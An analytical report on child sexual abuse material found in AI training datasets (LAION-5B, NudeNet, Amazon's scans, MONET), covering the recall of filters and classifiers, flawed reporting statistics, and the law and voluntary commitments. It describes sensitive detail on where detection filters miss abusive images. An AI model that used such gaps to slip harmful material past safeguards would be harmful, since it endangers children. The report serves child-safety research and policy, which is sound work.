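In December 2023, Thiel told Hendrix that restricting access to the datasets made some sense, but that most of the harm came from the models. He knew of no platform that had removed a model. He estimated that people had built thousands of models on version 1.5, which he considered a "toxic base-level model" that developers should abandon.

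Runway ML took version 1.5 off Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. The company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News, and did not mention child safety in that explanation. Days earlier, the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris had asked Runway why the model was still available. Since at least May, Harris had been working, with advice from Thorn, on an essay about hosting platforms and the misuse of version 1.5.

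Thiel praised LAION's cleanup and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Runway's decision did little to achieve this, since existing copies and the models built from them remained in use. Version 1.1, which CompVis trained on the English part of LAION-5B without filtering by unsafe score, was still on Hugging Face in June 2026 and had 69,003 downloads in the previous month.

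A model can be called "tainted" because of what it was trained on or because of what it can generate, and the two do not always coincide. The research version of Re-LAION-5B excludes the known abuse images but keeps most of the legal pornography and the ordinary pictures of children. A model trained on it would not be covered by a ban on models built from the original LAION-5B, but it might still be able to combine what it learned from both kinds of images to generate abuse imagery.

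## NudeNet and Amazon: illegal material found in other training data

In October 2025, C3P, the Canadian organization that had reviewed Thiel's matches, reported finding abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset much smaller than LAION-5B that is used to train nudity detectors. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found a large amount of suspected CSAM in data for its AI models. Amazon later determined that nearly all of its matches were wrong, but they had already distorted American statistics on AI and child abuse.

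### What C3P found in NudeNet

NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosting services and adult pornography sites. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, had offered it since June 2019. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), reports that image-matching software and human reviewers found nearly 680 images in NudeNet that C3P knows or suspects are CSAM or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims. C3P did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

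That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one suspected entry in 1.8 million in LAION-5B. Much of the difference must come from what the two datasets contain, since NudeNet's maker was collecting nudity and LAION was collecting images of all kinds. But even among the 176 million LAION-5B entries with high unsafe scores, only about one in 55,000 was suspected CSAM. The searches also differed, since C3P had the images and could lawfully look at them. Its count includes harmful images of minors that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

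### Why a nudity filter could not have cleaned it

Training a nudity detector takes many explicit images, and the easiest way to get them is to scrape pornography sites and social media, where a collector can't tell how old everyone is. In this case, the training data included illegal material of the kind that such detectors are meant to help keep out.

The tool could not have fixed the problem either, because a nudity detector flags both legal pornography and abuse images. Deleting everything it flagged would have cut only 3% of LAION's dataset, but it would have removed most of what made NudeNet useful. NudeNet's maker would have needed hash lists or help from an organization like C3P. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, calls the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable".

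LAION's own classifier may have the same flaw. Many of its roughly 274,000 NSFW training images came from LAION-400M, in which Birhane and colleagues had seen plainly illegal pictures.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. If those 50 are typical, about 65 of the projects worked with the images. The others did not need them. Riccio et al., Qu et al. and Xu et al., for example, all included the NudeNet classifier in their comparisons. A classifier outputs only labels or scores, so it can't produce new abuse images as an image generator might.

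C3P sent a removal notice to the administrators of Academic Torrents, and the images it had identified are no longer available there. As with LAION-5B, the removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded, in this case over a period of six years. C3P also wants university ethics boards to ask where AI researchers get their data and to require reasonable steps against CSAM. The University of Washington had not required ethics approval for LAION-5B.

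### The developer who lost his Google account

C3P investigated NudeNet because of a tip. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* identifies the source as Mark Russo, an independent developer who was building an app to detect NSFW images on a user's device. To test it on NudeNet, he unpacked the collection in his Google Drive. On July 31, 2025, Google suspended his account for content involving child sexual abuse. He lost 14 years of email, as well as the services that ran his apps and earned him advertising income.

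Russo appealed the same day, explaining that he had believed NudeNet was a reputable research dataset containing only adults. Google rejected this appeal and a second one. Russo also reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P. Google restored the account only after 404 Media asked about it, and a Google spokesperson said the review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

Google's software correctly detected CSAM in the files, but the company then mistakenly treated a developer with a well-known research dataset like someone who collects abuse images. Cases like this could discourage others from reporting what they find. NudeNet may have stayed online for so long because a researcher who kept it on a university server without similar scanning would have had no warning.

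### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon scans data from the public web before using it to train its models. According to a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an automatic tool used hash matching to compare the data with a database of known images of real victims. Amazon removed any matches and reported them to NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, the US system for such reports. NCMEC called Amazon "an outlier". Google and OpenAI had also found and reported possible CSAM in their training data. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its own, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any.

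In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said it had reported 1,098,047 items in 2025. People then reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. This suggests that it used perceptual hashing, in which the user decides how similar two image fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

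The false positive rate was still very low. In its report on CSAM for 2025, Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most one item in about 1,800. But abuse images were so rare that even this rate produced 250 wrong matches for every correct one, a precision of 0.4%. A perceptual hash match on web data is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, unless the threshold is strict or a person checks the result.

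The confirmed items are more useful for comparing Amazon's data with LAION-5B. If Amazon scanned eight billion items, the 4,376 confirmed ones would be one in 1.8 million, the same as the rate of suspected entries in LAION-5B. Amazon hasn't published the exact number it scanned, so the true rate could be a few times higher or lower. Nobody outside the company has checked its data.

### Good for removal, bad for reporting

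The loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning the data, because each wrong match removed only one harmless item out of billions. Amazon also checked for known CSAM before training, as Thiel had recommended.

The same threshold was a bad choice for reporting, because every wrong match went to an organization that has to identify cases where a child is in danger. Amazon could have removed everything that matched and reported only what people had confirmed. Amazon Photos, its photo storage service, already has reviewers verify matches, and the service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Reviewing the training data was a bigger job, but it was possible. At ten seconds per item, 1.1 million items would take one person about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Amazon had finished the review by the time it wrote to Grassley.

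### Why the reports were of little use to investigators

A useful report from a social media company usually includes details about the user, the image itself and a possible location, which police can follow up. An image from the public web may not lead to a user, but NCMEC can use its web address to ask the host to remove it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

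NCMEC told the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the image or even its hash (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Without a file or an address, NCMEC could not check whether a match was correct or whether the image was still online. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that "there's nothing then that can be done with those reports".

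According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said in its defence that it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it would not have enough information for actionable reports. It told Bloomberg that this was because of how the data was sourced. Yet by April, Amazon had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", so it could recover at least some of the addresses. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

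The warning also seems to have left out the false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about them only a week before the Bloomberg story. She blames Amazon for knowingly sending so many useless reports but also asks why NCMEC had not found out sooner what the reports meant.

### How the scans distorted the statistics

CSAM in training data is a different problem from AI-generated CSAM, because it existed before the model. Amazon's tool searched specifically for images of real victims. But the CyberTipline form had only one box for both problems, labelled "Generative AI", and companies also ticked it for several other reasons, such as a user typing a request for abuse images.

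In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months and wrongly described them as a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports (78%), none of which concerned an AI-generated image. The newspaper soon published a correction, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction mentioned only AI-generated material and attempts to create it, not training data. Pfefferkorn found the same mistake in a press release for a US Senate bill.

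Pfefferkorn then overcorrected by concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, partly because McNulty had said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". But even without Amazon, there were 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 from all companies in all of 2024. The 2024 total may be inflated as well, because Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports that year, almost half the total if it ticked the same box then.

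NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave the first breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. NCMEC later updated one category on its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, raising the number of reports in which AI's role is unknown from 133,000 to 200,000.

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's matches in training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
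| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Use of AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI's role unknown | 200,000+ |

Only 7,000 of these reports clearly concern people who made or had AI-generated CSAM. Apart from Amazon's reports, the largest known category, with 145,000 reports, involves users putting existing abuse files into AI tools. Such a report doesn't necessarily mean that the tool produced a new image.

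The reports Amazon retracted make up about 5% of the 21.3 million CyberTipline reports of all kinds that NCMEC counted in 2025.

### Do training-data scans explain the 8,400% rise?

In November 2026, news outlets reported that AI-related reports had risen by more than 8,400% in two years. International Business Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) traces the figure to Childlight, a child safety research institute, which compared the 4,700 reports of 2023 with more than 400,000 in 2025:

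(400,000 − 4,700) / 4,700 = 84.1, or about 8,410%

This matches the 8,411% increase reported in Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). Including Amazon's reports would have raised the 2025 total to 1.5 million and the increase to about 31,800%. Amazon's false positives therefore did not contribute to the 8,400% rise. The total may still include the 4,376 confirmed reports, but they would make up only about 1% of it.

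Scans by other companies account for a small part of the increase. Without their 12,000 reports, it would be about 8,200%. The share could be larger, because some of the 200,000 reports in which AI's role is unknown may also come from training data.

The figure doesn't measure AI-generated CSAM, although Childlight's website presents it as a rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". The reports all went to one American system, and half of them don't show what AI was used for. The starting point may also be too low, since NCMEC did not give companies a way to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of real children, and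 mixtures of the two.

Counts of images that people have examined are better evidence. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF in Britain identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore 2.8 times that of 2025. Some of the increase could come from more searching, but none of it comes from companies scanning their training data.

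## MONET, 2026: how a new open dataset is filtered

Some newer open datasets are selected from older web-scraped ones and inherit their safety problems. Jasper Research, part of the AI company Jasper, released one such dataset, MONET, in May 2026 for training image generators. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe reducing 2.9 billion image-text pairs to 103.8 million. Their safety filtering used LAION's cleaned dataset, three NSFW classifiers and a final inspection by hand.

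### From 2.9 billion images to 118.6 million

MONET's largest source was the English part of LAION-5B, followed by COYO, a collection of 747 million image-text pairs that also comes from Common Crawl. Aubin and colleagues kept about 91 million images from these two sources, discarding those that were smaller than 512 × 512 pixels or scored below 5 on LAION's attractiveness scale. They added four smaller collections and about 14 million AI-generated images, removed duplicates within each source, and then began the safety filtering.

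| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 121.1 million |
| LAION entries missing from the cleaned release | 1.29 million | 119.8 million |
| Flagged by at least one of three classifiers | 1.19 million | 118.6 million |
| Inspection by hand | 0 | 118.6 million |
| Remaining duplicates | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Small images, stock-photo sites and watermarks | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

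In the first safety step, the team kept an entry from LAION only if it was also in the research-safe version of Re-LAION-5B. MONET therefore benefits from LAION's hash matching in 2024 and its removal of entries with an unsafe score above 0.45. This step removed 1.29 million images, but some were probably harmless, because the safe version also lacks many entries whose absence LAION's safety filters don't explain.

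This step covered only the LAION entries. COYO draws on the same web archive, so an image that LAION had removed could still reach MONET through COYO if the classifiers missed it.

Two of the three classifiers are public: Falcon, which Panchal and colleagues tested as FalconsAI, and Bumble's Private Detector. The third is Jasper's own. Falcon gives only a yes or no, while the other two give scores. Aubin and colleagues used Bumble's recommended threshold for Private Detector and tuned the threshold for Jasper's classifier by hand. In their appendix on filtering, they give neither threshold as a number and report no error rates for any of the three classifiers. They publish the Bumble score of every image, so users can apply a stricter threshold.

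The appendix shows pictures from different score ranges. Those just above Bumble's threshold were mostly mild or harmless, and the nudity in them was typically in sculptures and paintings. Aubin and colleagues call Falcon "highly conservative" because many of the images it rejected were not clearly unsafe. Panchal and colleagues found that Falcon missed most unsafe images. Both findings can be right, because when unsafe images are rare, a classifier can miss most of them and still have mostly false alarms among the images it flags.

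Together, the three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pool, so the team lost at most that share of its images to false alarms in this step. This is a small loss for a dataset maker with billions of images to choose from.

### What the one-flag rule buys

Aubin and colleagues removed an image if any classifier flagged it, because they expected the classifiers to miss different images. How much this helps depends on whether they do. If the misses of two classifiers are independent, an unsafe image gets through only when both happen to miss it:

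combined recall = 1 − (1 − recall A) × (1 − recall B)

If two classifiers with 90% recall miss images independently, their combined recall is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. If they miss exactly the same images, it stays at 90%. Adding a third classifier with 90% recall would raise combined recall to 99.9% in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Among a million unsafe images, the three classifiers would miss 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

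False positives can add up in the same way. If each of three classifiers wrongly flags 1% of safe images, the rule removes 1% of safe images when the classifiers all flag the same ones and 3% when they all flag different ones.

Published tests give a rough idea of the recall of the two public classifiers. Falcon caught 41% of the unsafe images in Panchal and colleagues' test, and Bumble's classifier caught 72% of the pornography in Riccio and colleagues' test. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch about 84%. If Bumble's classifier catches everything that Falcon does, the figure stays at 72%. The two tests used different images, so neither result predicts recall on MONET, but they suggest that the filtering depends heavily on Jasper's own classifier, which outsiders can't test.

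### How far classifiers share their errors

Riccio and colleagues counted how often their three classifiers agreed on artworks. The last column of the table below is the share of images that at least one classifier would have flagged if their decisions had been independent.

| | Flagged by the strictest classifier | Flagged by at least one | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,173 nudes from WikiArt | 35.8% | 39.5% | 45.3% |
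| 143 censored works | 47.9% | 61.5% | 73.3% |

In both collections, the actual share lies between what complete overlap and independence would produce. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt nudes, whereas independence would predict about seven. One reason may be that two of them are related. NudeNet's developers first trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's NSFW model had labelled, and OpenNSFW2 is a version of that model. Some pictures are also harder to classify than others, which produces shared errors even between unrelated classifiers.

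These are false alarms if artistic nudes count as safe, and the one-flag rule can produce many more of them than a single classifier would. Bumble's classifier alone flagged 7.4% of the WikiArt nudes, about a fifth of the share that the three classifiers flagged together.

There is less evidence about misses. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V had passed as safe. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and GPT-4V missed 14.4%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same 4.4%. The test set would then have to contain about 1,300 hateful images, nearly a third of its unsafe images across 11 categories. That is unlikely, so the two models probably share many of their misses, even though Q16 is a small classifier built on CLIP and GPT-4V is a large vision-language model.

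In Riccio and colleagues' two collections, the one-flag rule added 39% and 54% of the extra flags expected if the classifiers had flagged images independently. If misses overlapped to a similar degree, two classifiers with 90% recall would together reach about 93 to 95%. This is a guess that extrapolates from art to pornography, but it is more realistic than the 99% expected if their misses were independent.

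MONET's public classifiers have different designs and came from different companies, which should reduce the overlap. Aubin and colleagues could have measured part of it by reporting how many images each classifier flagged alone and how many it flagged along with the others. If they had also checked some flagged images by hand, they could have roughly estimated how many unsafe images all three missed.

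### What the final inspection can show

In the last safety step, the team took a small set of known NSFW images and used DINOv2, an image model from Meta, to find their 100 nearest neighbours in the pool. They looked at these images, found no further harmful content, and took this as evidence that the earlier steps had worked.

If a random sample of n images contains no unsafe ones, a simple rule limits the unsafe share of the whole pool with 95% confidence:

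unsafe share < 3 / n

For 100 images the limit is 3%, or about 3.6 million of the 118.6 million. A random sample of that size would have been nearly worthless. But Aubin and colleagues looked where unsafe images were most likely to be, so finding none is good evidence that the filters had removed pictures closely resembling the known examples. It is no evidence about other kinds of unsafe images. If the examples were pornographic photographs, for instance, the search would probably have missed explicit drawings.

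DINOv2 was a sensible choice. It was trained on images without captions, so it may well find images that a CLIP-based search would miss.

It would also have been useful to have people check a random sample for explicit content. The team already paid annotators to compare captions for 5,000 images in another part of the project. If those images were a random sample and the annotators had also looked for explicit content, finding none would have put the unsafe share at no more than 0.06%, or about 71,000 images. Checking by hand is impractical for much rarer material. To rule out a rate of one in 1.8 million, the rate of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, people would have to look at 5.4 million images without finding any.

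### DataComp's test on random web images

*DataComp* filtered images with a retrained version of LAION's classifier, which had an accuracy of 97.4% on held-out images, compared with 96.1% for the original. To choose a threshold, *DataComp* then ran the classifier on 40,000 random images from Common Crawl and compared the results with those of Google's SafeSearch, a commercial service that labelled 3.5% of the images as explicit.

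| Threshold | Flagged by the filter | Published "false positive rate" | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

The published rates can't be false positive rates in the usual sense. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter flagged 14.4% of the images and Google flagged 3.5%, so the filter alone flagged at least 10.9%. That is at least 11.3% of the images Google didn't flag, three times the published figure. The team chose this threshold anyway, and at least three quarters of the images the filter flagged were ones Google had passed.

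The team also checked images by hand and reports two "true positives" at this threshold. These were probably explicit pictures that Google caught and the filter missed, since the team presents the low number as a good result. If so, two misses among the roughly 34,000 images that passed would correspond to about 750,000 in *DataComp*'s full collection of 12.8 billion. Because the count is so small, the estimate ranges from 90,000 to 2.7 million. It would also leave out any explicit images that both the filter and Google missed, and classifiers tend to miss the same images.

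The later audit *Who's in and who's out?* found explicit captions that had passed *DataComp*'s text filter. Five of them contained words suggesting that the person shown was young. Such words also occur in captions for legal pornography, and the researchers chose not to look at the images. They argue that neural-network filters cannot guarantee the removal of CSAM and that dataset makers also need other methods.

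### LAION's classifier in current software

Dataset makers can still use LAION's original classifier without retraining it. The NSFW filter in NVIDIA's data-curation software downloads the classifier, a file of about 20 megabytes, from LAION on first use, according to the guide *NSFW Filter*, which was still in the documentation for version 26.04, from 2026. By default, the filter removes images with scores above 0.5, the threshold LAION suggested in 2022.

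This makes the outside tests of the classifier relevant to new datasets. Leu and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless pictures of women at a threshold of 0.7, which is less strict than the default, so a team that keeps the default setting will probably lose many such pictures too. NVIDIA's guide gives no error rates. Xu and colleagues tested the classifier at a threshold of 0.8, so their results don't describe the default setting either.

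### Which datasets their makers have checked for known CSAM

LAION compared Re-LAION-5B with lists from the IWF and C3P. In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked PixelProse, a University of Maryland dataset of 16 million images with new captions. They ran the about 6.2 million images taken from *DataComp*'s collection through PhotoDNA and removed 92 matches. For the rest, they relied on checks that the source datasets' makers had already done with commercial services.

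Singla and colleagues think the 92 matches were probably false positives because Google's Gemini model, which wrote the captions and blocks content that endangers children, had not flagged them. This is weak evidence on its own, since Gemini can also miss illegal images. But the match rate was one in 67,000, about 27 times the rate of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. At LAION-5B's rate, the team would have found three or four matches. Most of the 92 may therefore have been wrong, as Amazon's were, but a few could have been real.

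*mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents with pictures, used Thorn's CSAM classifier with a low threshold of 0.4 to reduce misses, and removed the whole document if it contained a flagged image. Such a classifier can recognize unreported abuse images but may miss known ones that a hash list would catch, so the two methods work best together.

Aubin and colleagues do not describe any hash-list comparison of their own among MONET's safety filters. Only the 46.3 million images from LAION have been through one, leaving 43.7 million other real images unchecked against a hash list. A check would be more valuable for MONET than for a dataset of links, because Jasper distributes a compressed version of each picture, from which software can rebuild a close copy. If a website deleted an illegal image, MONET's users would still have the compressed version.

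### Can small teams get the lists?

The IWF gives its members access to its hash list (IWF, *Our Dynamic Lists*). In 2025 it also launched Image Intercept, which gives small companies free access to a database of 2.9 million hashes. The UK Home Office helped fund the service (UK Safer Internet Centre, *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages*, 2025). That year, Image Intercept compared 12.6 million images and videos with the list and found 16,339 matches (IWF, *Image Intercept*).

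A dataset team may not qualify, because the IWF designed the service for platforms where users upload or share images. The free version is also limited to a million checks a month. At that rate, checking MONET's 118.6 million images would take almost ten years, and checking only the 43.7 million real images from sources other than LAION would take more than three and a half years. The IWF invites companies that need more checks to ask about other options.

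Small teams have found other ways. LAION got its lists directly from the IWF and C3P, and the Maryland team used PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA could check those 43.7 million images in about 101 days at the default rate of five requests a second, which limited Thiel's investigation. Jasper spent several months building MONET, so a team that arranged access at the start could run such a check alongside its other work.

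## Laws and voluntary commitments on illegal material in training data

A dataset maker must find CSAM before removing it, and the search can be a crime. Software must download an image to compute its fingerprint, and a person may need to look at the image to confirm a match. Not searching can be legally safer, because many possession offences depend on what the holder knew or had reason to suspect. But the images then stay in the dataset, and later users download them too. Stanford worked within the law by having PhotoDNA fetch the images and C3P's analysts view them, but few dataset makers have such an arrangement.

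### Who may hold, view and report the material

The main American rules are in sections 2252A and 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code. The British ones are in the Protection of Children Act 1978, the Criminal Justice Act 1988 and the Online Safety Act 2023. In the EU, a 2011 directive sets out what member states must criminalize, and the Digital Services Act covers reporting.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
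|---|---|---|---|
| Main offences | Knowingly possessing the material, or accessing it with intent to view it | Possessing or "making" an indecent photograph of a child; courts treat a deliberate download as making | Intentional possession and knowing access "without right" |
| Exceptions that could matter to a dataset maker | Fewer than three images, if the person promptly destroys or reports them | For possession, a legitimate reason; for making, a need to prevent, detect or investigate crime | Member states may allow scientific, medical or police purposes |
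| Who must report | Online service providers that know of the material | Search services and services where users share content | Hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety |

The American exception covers possession of fewer than three images, which is too narrow for a large dataset. At LAION-5B's rate of one suspected entry in 1.8 million, a random subset of 5.4 million images would contain about three. There is no general exception for research. Online services that report CSAM to NCMEC are protected from lawsuits and criminal charges over those reports, but the law defines these services as ones that provide communication or remote computing. A group that only compiles a dataset probably provides neither, in which case it has no duty to report what it finds and no special protection if it does.

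In Britain, a researcher charged with possessing illegal images can argue that they had a legitimate reason. However, downloading an image usually counts as making it, and that defence does not apply to making. The researcher would instead have to show that the download was necessary to prevent or detect crime. Prosecutors and police have published a memorandum on how they treat people who handle such images in their work, including the IWF's analysts.

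The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a duty to report suspected child sex offences, but only for adults in England who do specified work with children. The duty applies to images that a person has seen, so a software match alone would not trigger it. It was not yet in force in the summer of 2026.

EU law leaves the exceptions to each member state, so a German nonprofit may have different options from a French company. The Digital Services Act prohibits governments from requiring hosting services to monitor everything they store. A site like Hugging Face must report some suspected crimes it learns of, but it has no general duty to look for them.

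Comparing hashes is the easiest method to use lawfully, because a hash is not a picture. LAION cleaned its dataset this way in 2024 without opening a link, which was possible only because it had computed the hashes a year earlier. A dataset maker that already downloads every image, for example to compute embeddings, takes on little extra risk by hashing the images at the same time. The risk rises if a hash matches, because the dataset maker can no longer claim ignorance. If a law punishes knowing possession but doesn't protect people who check, dataset makers have a reason not to check.

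### Does a list of links count as possession?

A web address that points to an illegal picture probably doesn't count as illegal material under American or British law. The American offence concerns material that "contains an image", and a web address doesn't contain one. British law extends the word "photograph" to stored data that can be converted into a photograph, but software cannot rebuild a picture from its address. Software can rebuild pictures from the compressed versions that MONET's makers distribute, so an illegal picture among those would probably count as a photograph under British law.

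Publishing links can still break other laws. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Britain and Germany have joined, requires countries to criminalize making CSAM available. Its explanatory report extends this to compiling links to CSAM sites "in order to facilitate access". LAION compiled its links for a different purpose and tried to filter out illegal images, so this description doesn't fit LAION well. That defense is weaker for someone who republishes the original table today, because they know some of the links led to CSAM, even if they don't know which ones.

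People who downloaded the pictures, and not just the table, may hold the illegal images themselves. Before December 2023, most could plausibly say they had no reason to suspect this. Stanford's report gave them a reason. That may matter in Britain, where the defence for someone who has not seen an image requires that they had no cause to suspect what it was.

The law is also unclear about models trained on the images. Gupta argues that the numbers stored in a model are probably not a "visual depiction" under American law, even if the model has memorized an abuse image and can reproduce it. He wants Congress to extend the definition to non-visual forms.

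### The Safety by Design commitments

On April 23, 2024, Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human announced voluntary commitments on AI and child safety. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the first ten signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The image-generation company Invoke joined that July.

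The signatories promised to avoid data with a known risk of containing CSAM, detect and remove any CSAM in their data, and report confirmed cases. They also promised to address the risk of training a model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children. This second promise also covers legal images, but "address" is vague, and a company could keep the promise without separating the two kinds of data.

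The commitments apply only to companies that build or host models and have signed them. They cover a company's own training data, not datasets that others publish, so LAION would have had no obligations under them. Hugging Face helped write the paper behind the commitments but has not signed them, and neither has Runway ML, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Stability AI did sign the voluntary commitments. If it had made and kept them in 2022, it would have had to check the LAION images before training its own models on them, and it might have discovered the CSAM a year before Stanford did. The links would still have been public, and Runway could have released Stable Diffusion 1.5 anyway.

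### Have the signatories kept their promises?

The main evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects their answers for the year to April 2025, which Thorn did not audit.

| Company | What it reports doing about its training data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Was setting up hash matching; had begun to run an NSFW filter on images from the web |
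| Google | Uses hash matching and classifiers; found and reported some CSAM in 2025 |
| Meta | Filters all data sources except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with their own CSAM screening |
| Metaphysic | Uses material from film studios, has people review every item, and found no CSAM |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity with its own classifiers and excludes certain websites |
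| OpenAI | Takes steps to remove CSAM, which it does not describe |

Civitai and Invoke answered that they had no training data to check because they did not develop their own models. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred to reports they had already published.

The companies' answers differ a good deal. A year after signing, Anthropic was still setting up the most basic check, though it had no models that produced images. Mistral AI reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this refers to its NSFW filter. They warn that CSAM can look different from other nudity, and that some exploitative images of children show no nudity at all. LAION's unsafe score can miss such images for the same reasons.

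Meta's exception is also questionable. To decide whether it can skip filtering, Meta considers factors such as whether a platform publicly says it screens for CSAM. But some of the CSAM Thiel found came from mainstream social media, where older uploads often go unchecked.

None of the companies in the table reports how much CSAM its checks miss. Amazon's roughly one million reports to NCMEC show that it scanned its data, even though nearly all the matches were wrong. Outsiders have little evidence about the checks at most of the other companies. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report quarterly, but some agreed only to annual reports, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*.

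The signatories also promised to test whether their models could produce CSAM, "within the bounds of law". Google says it wrote more than 19,000 prompts for child safety tests and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. But Meta points out that American law prohibits creating or attempting to create CSAM even in a test, so companies can't directly test whether their models can produce it.

### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

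In July 2025, US senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill specifically about CSAM in scraped training data. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology one year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting such material. The institute would have to consult universities, nonprofits and AI developers, and the National Science Foundation would support research on better methods.

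Unlike the Safety by Design commitments, the bill covers dataset makers directly. It defines a "data collector" as anyone who specializes in collecting and preparing large amounts of data for AI training, which describes LAION well. The framework would apply to data collectors and AI developers, but not to people who only use AI systems or build them into products.

The bill would also protect both groups from legal action over detecting, removing or reporting CSAM, as long as they followed the framework and did not act recklessly or with gross negligence. This would solve only part of the legal problem. The bill rules out any "cause of action", a term that normally refers to civil lawsuits, whereas the existing protection for online services explicitly includes criminal charges, so it might not reassure dataset makers who fear prosecution. The bill also doesn't mention independent auditors.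 It would probably not have protected Thiel, who was neither developing a commercial AI system nor collecting training data.

The senators describe a narrower aim than the bill's text does. In *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Office of Senator Cornyn, 2025), they say the bill would "encourage" developers to remove *known* CSAM from data they compile or obtain. The bill's text refers to "any" such material, which would include images not on any hash list. Detecting those images requires classifiers and people who may lawfully review the results, and the bill does not specify who may do that review.

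A framework like this might have helped in 2021, when LAION relied on its own filter of CLIP keywords, because an official guide that recommended hash lists would have made that choice harder to defend. But LAION could have ignored the guide, and the bill does not guarantee access to the lists. *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), on the legislation tracker LegiList, showed no progress by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again.

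### Britain's testing defence and ban on image generators

Britain has gone further than the United States on testing models. In November 2025, the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI could produce CSAM. He said developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. The government proposed a legal defence for testers it had authorized, which would also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming.

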